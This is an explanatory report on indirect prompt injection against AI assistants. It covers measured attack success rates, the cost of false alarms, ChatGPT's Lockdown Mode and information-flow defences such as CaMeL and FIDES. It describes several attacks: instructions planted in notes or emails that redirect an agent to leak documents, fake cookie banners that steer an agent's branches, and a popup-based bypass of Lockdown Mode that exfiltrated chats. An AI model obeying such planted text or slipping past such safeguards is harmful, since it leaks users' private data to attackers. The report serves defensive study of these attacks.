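Training has improved since then, as results for close predecessors of today's leading models show. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 (an earlier version of Fable 5.2), and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

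OpenAI's results are in a similar range. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026. By October, the rate was 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, succeeded against GPT-6 Sol 0.01% of the time, so retrieved documents are evidently still the harder problem.

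The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from an outside test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from finding weaknesses. But if its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon has withstood every other known test, and only long, realistic tasks have exposed a weakness.

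Anthropic reported in a system card in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both statements can be true because the card covers several tests, and Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on the tests for coding and computer use.

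### Why the rates can't be compared

Meta SecAlign's failure rate varied widely with the test. It failed 2% of the time against a fixed list of attacks, 32% against emails from the Microsoft contest and 96% against an attacker who adapted to it. The older SecAlign, which differs from Meta SecAlign, failed 32.5% of the time in Rahman and Kim's test.

Testers also calculate attack success rates differently. Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 is the success rate after 15 attempts, while OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol is an average over attacks. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, about 35% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. This doesn't show that Opus 5 is many times safer, because OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks and tasks.

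When no attacks succeed, the reason may be only that the test is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a newer automated attacker, reports that OpenAI's latest models already score too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much. The same was true when GPT-4o resisted all of Rahman and Kim's openly worded attacks.

The probability that a company will lose data also depends on how many people attack it, whether the assistant retrieves their text and whether an output channel is open, so these figures alone don't give that probability.

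### How a low rate adds up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Willison's complaint about filters that stop 99% of attacks is based on this arithmetic. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

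Real attempts are rarely independent, which greatly affected the results for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that rate by the eighth. Some scenarios were apparently much harder to break than others, and repetition helped little with those. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

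The formula can also overestimate the defender's chances, because it assumes that attackers don't learn from their failures. Participants in LLMail-Inject refined an email until it worked and then reused the idea at other levels. A criminal can also send one email to a hundred companies and needs only one of them to leak.

Vendors can make repeated attempts harder. An email provider that notices dozens of suspicious messages from one sender can block the rest, whereas the contest let people fail hundreds of times without penalty. A low attack success rate protects users much better if the attacker gets only a few attempts.

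### The cost of wrongly blocked documents

Making a classifier stricter lets it catch more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked too ordinary for a classifier to flag without many more false alarms. The classifiers they tested already produced more false alarms than other defences did.

LLMail-Inject set each classifier to block fewer than 5% of harmless texts. At 5%, someone who receives 60 outside emails a day would lose three of them from the assistant's answers. In the later replay, with stricter thresholds, the detectors flagged none of the 300 harmless emails, which were all synthetic. With so small a sample, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 outside emails a day would lose 100. If one of the 10,000 was an attack, reviewers would see 100 false alarms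 for each real one and would soon expect every alarm to be false.

The errors would also affect some users more than others. Buyers and managers' assistants get many emails containing requests, which injections also contain. Security staff would be affected too, because articles about injection quote examples of it.

The user may not notice that a document is missing. Someone who asks what a customer has agreed to could get a confident answer based on all the emails except the latest, which the classifier had blocked. The assistant could avoid this by naming the messages it left out, so the user can open them. This would interrupt the user occasionally, but much less than approving every action would.

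Marking can also make an assistant less useful. In LLMail-Inject, Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3, the contest's other model, when there were many emails to read. The researchers suspect that Phi-3 couldn't handle the complicated formatting, which would have kept it from reading the emails and following the attackers' instructions in them.

Training avoids most of these drawbacks when it works, because the model can ignore a planted instruction and still summarise the rest of the email. It is therefore worth having, even though it can't guarantee anything. OpenAI wrote in its post on Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it expects to keep retraining its models against new attacks.

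## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: what is switched off and what is lost

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits most of the features that contact the web or other companies' services. It tries to stop private data from reaching an attacker even when the model follows an injected instruction. It doesn't prevent indirect prompt injection itself. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

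OpenAI released the mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic. Willison (2026) considers determinism crucial because a sufficiently devious attack can subvert an AI system that judges what to block.

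### What each restriction blocks

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Output channel affected | Task the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only | Requests to an attacker's site | Checking this morning's news or train times |
| Images | No web images in ordinary answers; uploads and image generation still work | Markdown images | Seeing photographs of a hotel |
| Deep research | Off | Addresses the research agent opens | Getting a long report from current sources |
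| Agent mode | Off | Forms and other actions on websites | Having ChatGPT book a table |
| File downloads | Off; uploaded files still work | Requests for files | Having ChatGPT find and chart a public spreadsheet |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access | Requests the code makes | Building a page that shows live exchange rates |
| Connected apps | Depends on the account | Requests and changes in other services | Updating a shared calendar |
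| Codex | Network access unchanged | None | None |

Lockdown Mode restricts browsing more than Safe Url, OpenAI's usual rule for web addresses. Under Safe Url, an attacker can still learn something from which permitted pages ChatGPT opens. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads from a private store and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a site's owner can't tell which page ChatGPT chose. The disadvantage is that search results may be out of date, incomplete or missing.

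OpenAI has returned to the simplest remedy for images, which is to show none from the web. This should also prevent the smaller leak of readers' IP addresses that Permiso found.

OpenAI says it disables some features entirely when it can't provide strong deterministic guarantees that data is safe. Agent mode is one example, because it often has to give a website information to complete a task. Booking a restaurant can require a name and telephone number, which software can't easily distinguish from stolen data.

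Losing file downloads matters much less, because the user can download a spreadsheet and upload it to ChatGPT in about a minute. ChatGPT then has the file without requesting a URL that could contain private data.

Canvas normally lets the user approve network access for code that ChatGPT has written, but Lockdown Mode removes that choice. Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands, so removing the choice is probably safer than asking the user. But this restriction works only if the environment running the code is properly isolated. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* reported a hidden internet connection from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs programs. That finding concerned ChatGPT in general, not Lockdown Mode specifically.

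Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex. A programmer who turns it on could easily assume that it covers Codex too, and then let Codex use the internet while working with stored passwords.

OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't mention links in ChatGPT's answers either. If links work as usual, clicking one could still leak data, although ChatGPT asks the user to approve some addresses first.

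### Connected apps

On personal and self-serve business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or making changes to them where this conflicts with the mode's protections. OpenAI names two affected features, Finances and shopping agents, but gives no full list, so users may have to find the others by trying them.

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off apps for larger organisations, because some of their essential work depends on apps. An administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within each app, employees in Lockdown Mode can use. The Lockdown Mode restrictions still apply if another role gives an employee more access.

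OpenAI advises these administrators against allowing any use of an app they don't trust. It also advises against letting ChatGPT make changes through a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result. A comment on a public GitHub project would be an obvious example. OpenAI rates three other kinds of access as medium risk:

- reading from a trusted app, which can supply the private data an attacker wants;
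- searching an index that administrators manage, which avoids some live requests but can still expose sensitive information;
- making changes that only trusted people can see.

OpenAI doesn't rate any kind of app access as low risk. The last item is particularly hard to judge, because Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user would have qualified, yet they leaked files.

Lockdown Mode can therefore protect two users quite differently. An employee whose administrator has allowed ten apps may have more open output channels than someone with a personal account.

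### One briefing with the mode on and off

Suppose a self-employed consultant has to brief a client tomorrow about a struggling supplier. The client's contracts are in the consultant's online storage, and news about the supplier comes out every day.

With Lockdown Mode off, the consultant connects the storage to ChatGPT, asks deep research for a briefing and gets a report with sources within half an hour. But the agent reads confidential contracts and strangers' web pages in the same task, and it can contact outside sites. If one of those pages contains planted instructions, the contracts could leak unless the model does not follow the instructions or one of OpenAI's other checks blocks the leak.

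With the mode on, the consultant has to download the contracts and upload them to ChatGPT, which can then find the termination clauses as well as before. For news, ChatGPT can search only saved pages, so it might miss a profit warning from that morning, which could be the most important fact in the briefing. Without deep research, the consultant also has to ask a series of questions and put the answers together. The job could easily take an hour or two longer.

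Personal users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. It would be a mistake for the consultant to do this in the chat that contains the contracts, even just to look up the news, because ChatGPT would regain access to the live web with the contracts still in its context window.

Using two chats would be safer. The consultant could research the news in an ordinary chat that contains no client documents, then paste the findings into the locked chat with the contracts. The pasted text might still contain planted instructions that distort the briefing, but those instructions would have far fewer ways to send the contracts out. The consultant should also turn off ChatGPT's memory, which Lockdown Mode doesn't change, so that the ordinary chat can't draw on details of the client's business. The copying takes a few minutes and recovers most of the lost usefulness, but only for someone who understands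 why the chats have to be separate.

### The HTML preview bypass

OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of exfiltration but isn't guaranteed to prevent it. Besides the risk from connected apps, OpenAI warns that unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques could still leak data. In 2026, the security company Check Point found a gap of this kind in ChatGPT's HTML previews, which run a web page's code and display the page inside the chat.

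Brinsa points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that previews arrived in February 2026, the same month as Lockdown Mode, and were not on OpenAI's published list of restricted features. OpenAI had recognised that previews were risky, so it ran them in a sandbox and had ChatGPT ask for the user's approval before a preview contacted an outside site or opened a new window.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that the approval step failed because the sandbox's permissions still allowed popup windows. A preview could bypass the approval request and open a window free of Lockdown Mode's restrictions. In one of ChatGPT's desktop apps, this allowed a zero-click leak. Check Point demonstrated it with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share, which sent the user's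 messages to the researchers' server during an ordinary conversation. In a browser, the user first had to click inside the preview.

*Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the popup permissions on 18 September 2026 and that Check Point confirmed the attack no longer worked. Check Point published its findings on 5 November and described no real attacks. Users probably lose very little from the fix, since few previews need a second window. It is also more reliable than the approval step, which ran inside the page it was supposed to control, because the browser enforces sandbox permissions from outside the page.

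The Hacker News reports that Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the previews a week before Check Point's disclosure. The flaw let an attacker take over a user's account through a shared chat.

The bypass shows a weakness of building a security mode from a list of features to restrict, because someone has to remember to add each new one. OpenAI could instead keep every new feature off in Lockdown Mode until its engineers have checked whether it can contact an outside site. Lockdown Mode users would get new features later, but they have already given up agent mode and would probably accept the delay.

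### Who the mode is for

OpenAI says it designed Lockdown Mode for a small group of security-conscious people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, argued that the loss of functionality is worthwhile for people at higher risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Making the mode compulsory would be hard to justify for a student who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays.

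Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a sufficiently determined attacker. This seems right, and OpenAI writes that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features. Most people will never face such an attacker, but an optional mode works badly for people who don't know they are targets, and attackers can send planted emails in bulk.

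Jungco suggests in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* that companies may need to define when employees should use the mode. Employees would lose access to fewer features under a rule based on the task than under one based on the person, because the same lawyer might need the mode for a merger but not for finding a restaurant. Personal users can turn the mode on or off for each chat, but administrators of larger organisations assign it to people or groups.

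For everyone else, OpenAI introduced a milder measure at the same time, an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. A developer who wants Codex to look up documentation online, for example, can still turn on network access, but sees the label on the settings screen with an explanation of what will change, what the risks are and when access is appropriate.

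The labels don't take any features away from users, but they don't close any output channels either. They should cause less fatigue than repeated approval requests, because people see them when choosing a setting rather than before every action. But the developer makes the decision once, perhaps while working on a harmless project, and may not reconsider it when Codex later works with customer data.

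OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It has not said how it will measure this. A missing label therefore means OpenAI considers a feature acceptable, which is a weaker assurance than Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

No figures have turned up for how many people use Lockdown Mode. The "millions" in Jungco's title are people who could turn it on. Data on how often users switch it off for a single chat, and for which tasks, would be especially useful because it would show which of the lost features they miss most.

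No comparable mode from another vendor has turned up either, though one may exist under a different name. Other vendors offer some of the same restrictions separately. For instance, developers can turn off Anthropic's fetch tool, and a company can keep outside email away from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Lockdown Mode's advantage for a personal user is that one switch covers several output channels, including some the user may never have heard of.

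## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and FIDES

Lockdown Mode blocks the same features whether or not planted text has influenced what ChatGPT is about to do. A more selective defence would block an action only if an attacker could have influenced it, or if it would send private data to someone not entitled to see it. This requires information-flow tracking, in which the system labels data by where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels before each action.

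*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents one such system, CaMeL, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents another, FIDES, built by researchers at Microsoft. In both, ordinary software rather than a language model decides whether an action goes ahead.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

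CaMeL extends the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but receives only the user's request. A quarantined model reads the emails and files but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to text by a name such as "email summary 1" without receiving the text itself.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never sees it. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find Bob's address, and planted text could make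 it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker, even though the plan hadn't changed.

CaMeL closes this gap by tracking each value while the plan runs:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
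2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the notes.
3. The quarantined model extracts the name and the address, and has to return each in the form the program specified.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record that the address came from the notes, for instance, and who may read the document.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for the email tool.

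CaMeL sends the document without asking the user if the policy treats the address as trusted, and can ask for approval if the address is unknown. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, proposes verifying such plans before they run. It stresses that only the interpreter calls tools, so an injection that manipulates the quarantined model can't send instructions back to the planner.

### How labels spread in FIDES

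FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other specifies who may read it, either by classing it as public or secret or by listing the people allowed.

When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result:

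readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planner in FIDES chooses one action at a time. If a tool's result contains untrusted text, FIDES stores that text in a variable, which the planner can refer to by name without seeing the contents, and leaves any trusted parts of the result visible. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and restricts what the planner may do.

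FIDES has two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from trusted data. A message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. Microsoft's follow-up paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), requires a tool that sends data out to satisfy only one of the two.

Suppose Ana makes the request about Bob's document. Ana, Bob and Carol may read the document, while Ana, Bob and Dan may read the notes. The notes could contain an outsider's text, so FIDES marks them untrusted and hides them from the planner. An isolated model extracts the address and the document's name, and both values inherit the notes' labels. The planner then fetches the document using the hidden name. Because that name came from the notes, only Ana and Bob, who may read both the notes and the document, may read the result.

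The address is untrusted, so the email can't pass the rule about trusted data. It passes the rule about readers if the address is Bob's, but not if an attacker has substituted another. The labels are also too restrictive, since FIDES would block sending the document to Carol even though she could open it herself.

This works well only because Bob already had access. People often ask for a document because they can't open it, and the check would then reject Bob's real address as well as the attacker's. Planted text could also change the document's name, so Bob might get a different file, though only one he is allowed to read.

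### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 simulated tasks in email and calendars, travel, banking and Slack, with 629 security test cases. Debenedetti led the work on both AgentDojo and CaMeL.

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none on FIDES with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks with the checks on, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting them by hand. Their reasons for discounting attacks included that the policy permitted the action, or that the attack had only altered some text.

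The table shows how much this protection reduced performance when there was no attack. The last column gives the number of tasks in which the right next step depends on the content of a document or message.

| Setting | Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks that depend on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 2 |
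| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 2 |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 7 |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 9 |

FIDES completed about 52% of the 97 tasks, compared with 82% for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent with policy checks added did even worse in every setting except travel, because a single untrusted email in its context window blocked most later actions. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered part of that loss.

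FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 was better at using the variables. With the policy checks off, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3 percentage points behind an ordinary agent.

Other teams have since rerun CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may explain part of the difference.

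Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured separately how CaMeL's planning and its policies affect task completion. They ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times per model. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. The checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished, while a few attacks succeeded without them.

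In their breakdown, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required a tool or file that the user's task would never call for. A program written before the assistant reads anything won't normally contain such a step, so planning alone should usually block these attacks, and the policies matter mainly for the other 47.

CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. FIDES also adds model calls whenever the planner queries the isolated model, and Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make it efficient.

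These zeros are stronger evidence than a zero for a classifier or a trained model, because an attacker can't change the planted text's label by rewording it. But the guarantee holds only as far as the labels and policies are correct.

### When the next step depends on a document

If a user asks an assistant to read a bill and pay it, the amount and payee come from the bill, so the payment depends on untrusted text. FIDES is designed to block such payments, and Costa and colleagues found that most of its failures with GPT-4o came from this kind of intended blocking. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions.

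Some failures were ordinary mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, the planner looked up a list of channels although the user had already named the channel. The list was untrusted, so the lookup blocked the rest of the task. In other tasks, the planner confused variable names.

FIDES can partly avoid the problem by limiting what the isolated model returns. If a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planner needs only a yes or no before choosing its next step. The isolated model can be restricted to that one-bit answer, which cannot contain planted instructions, and a policy can then permit the planner to act on it. Planted text could still cause a false "yes", and the tests on AgentDojo did not include this limited-output feature.

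CaMeL has more trouble with these tasks because it writes the whole program in advance. The program can include branches for different outcomes, but CaMeL can't add steps later. The planner also needs each tool's output format in advance, so developers have to document formats that an ordinary agent can work out from the output itself.

The problem is worst for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where almost every click depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other likely events. The plans grew to about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some smaller models improved by up to 19%.

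More branches also give an attacker more options. A fake cookie banner can trigger the branch that the planner wrote for real banners, making the agent click a malicious advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They ran their agent without data policies, reasoning that a click at certain coordinates is harder to check against a policy than an email to a named recipient. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but they expect any such check to be probabilistic.

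Garby and colleagues found a more surprising failure in CaMeL with its policy checks off. When the user asked it to follow the instructions in a file, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The plan was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it let the file's author choose the action, and two attacks succeeded as a result.

Their own agent, Randori, can decide while planning to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted, which they call endorsement. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs. Without endorsement, the two other models they tested each completed five or six fewer runs. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. In both, the user had asked it to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

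Failing that task is hardly the defence's fault, because the user has told the assistant to obey a document that an attacker can edit. Garby and colleagues quote TypeGuard's developers, who say of their own system's tests that many AgentDojo tasks involve flows that "no secure policy would admit". With policies on, TypeGuard completed 8 of the 21 Slack tasks, down from 15, and CaMeL completed 7. Some of the lost usefulness therefore comes from refusing requests that are unsafe as the user phrased them. A real user would still want the bill paid, and would have to confirm the details.

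### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can apply a much simpler rule without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for a leak, but its third property also covers actions such as deleting files or making payments. An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

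Meta gives examples of what a developer might give up. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's details would ask before every booking and open only URLs from trusted sources. A research assistant that can visit any site would run in a browser without the user's logins or private data. A coding agent with access to a company's internal systems would read only material by approved authors.

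Ana's request has all three properties because the assistant reads notes that outsiders may have influenced, opens private storage and sends an email. Under the Rule of Two, Ana would have to approve the email every time. FIDES would let the assistant send it without asking her if Bob was already allowed to read the document and the notes. Labelling the data therefore saves Ana an interruption, but someone has to build and maintain the labels.

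An agent can also change properties partway through a session. It might research a question on the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This works for a task that ends with an answer on the user's screen, but not for one that ends with an email.

Meta acknowledges that an agent following the rule can still give its user false information, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also admits that the rule poorly suits background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise instead, but that would make the protection probabilistic again.

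### Who writes the policies and how often the user is asked

Debenedetti and colleagues concede that CaMeL "suffers from users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison, who calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't simply add more AI, is deeply nervous about anything that requires users to think about security policies. After two decades working on application security, he still finds the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service confusing. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

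Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the two basic rules, about trusted data and permitted readers, are generic enough to cover most practical situations. This greatly reduces the number of policies, but the data still needs labels. Costa and colleagues assume that labels already exist or that software can infer them, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they note that the email may have been shared more widely. They also suggest that a classifier could promote a document from untrusted to trusted, but warn that relying on such judgements weakens the guarantee.

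Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that labels spread automatically through tool calls, but according to the toolkit's documentation, developers are responsible for securing data flows and configuring their tools. A developer who marks a public web form as trusted would therefore get little protection from FIDES.

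The release lets companies add FIDES to agents they build themselves, but it doesn't mean Microsoft 365 Copilot uses it. Other teams have rerun CaMeL's published code, but no known product is built on it.

The other common objection is that users will have to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code. Kolluri and colleagues reply that information-flow tracking reduces the number of requests, because many agents already ask before every consequential action, while an agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy.

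They counted approval requests on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. The ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks without any approval, and FIDES completed 50%. Prudentia, a new version whose planner is given the policies and tries to avoid breaking them, completed 59%.

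Kolluri and colleagues point out that researchers had previously compared protected agents that could never ask for help with unprotected agents that could do anything. When all the agents could ask for approval, FIDES completed about as many tasks as the ordinary agent. Many of the failures behind the 30-point gap in the first FIDES results could therefore become interruptions.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document rather than approve each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the email is genuine, and the agent can do all ten. This is much more convenient, but a mistaken endorsement does more damage because it covers all ten actions.

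The approval counts come from runs without attacks. For an agent under attack, Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop every consequential action an attacker caused. This is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands. Fewer approval requests might make people more careful, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this and leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

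On WASP, a test in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking the user anything. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to know what to do next.

### What the labels miss

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Garby and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that manages a bank account. Suppose its program starts with a public note saying the customer is rich, and changes the note only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret. The unchanged note then reveals that the balance is high, and the policy lets the program act on it. Security researchers have known about this type of leak since the 1970s.

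CaMeL can also leak information through its error handling. If a program fails, CaMeL prompts the planner to try again, but the code that does this runs outside the interpreter and doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL censors its error messages to limit this, but this comes with no formal guarantee.

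FIDES deliberately leaves a similar gap. It tracks data that the assistant copies or combines, but not what an observer could infer from the assistant's choice among permitted actions. Costa and colleagues defend this as a practical compromise. A stricter rule would essentially forbid the assistant from writing anything public after reading anything secret, which would make most office work impossible.

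As an alternative, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes on the labels. They give a computer-checked proof that secrets can't influence public results, except through whether a program finishes. But they have tested an agent written in LLMbda only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and someone still has to label the sources correctly.

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Each agent ran CaMeL without data policies. One read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner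 read the planted instruction as trusted text, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into two parts. The receiving planner sees the instruction, while data from tools is passed separately in variables the planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, averaged over five models. The rate was 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and zero with multi-CaMeL. However, multi-CaMeL builds on the original interpreter and can still miss secrets that a program reveals by skipping a line.

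Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point for those two. These figures don't include the effect of data policies, which nearly halved CaMeL's score in the banking tests.

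The benefit on this test also shrank with newer models. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but 1.5% against Fable 5, and all 949 failed against GPT-5.5. Adding the defence to GPT-5.5 would have reduced the number of completed tasks without preventing any attacks in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the test's fixed attacks may be too weak, since attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in a large public competition.
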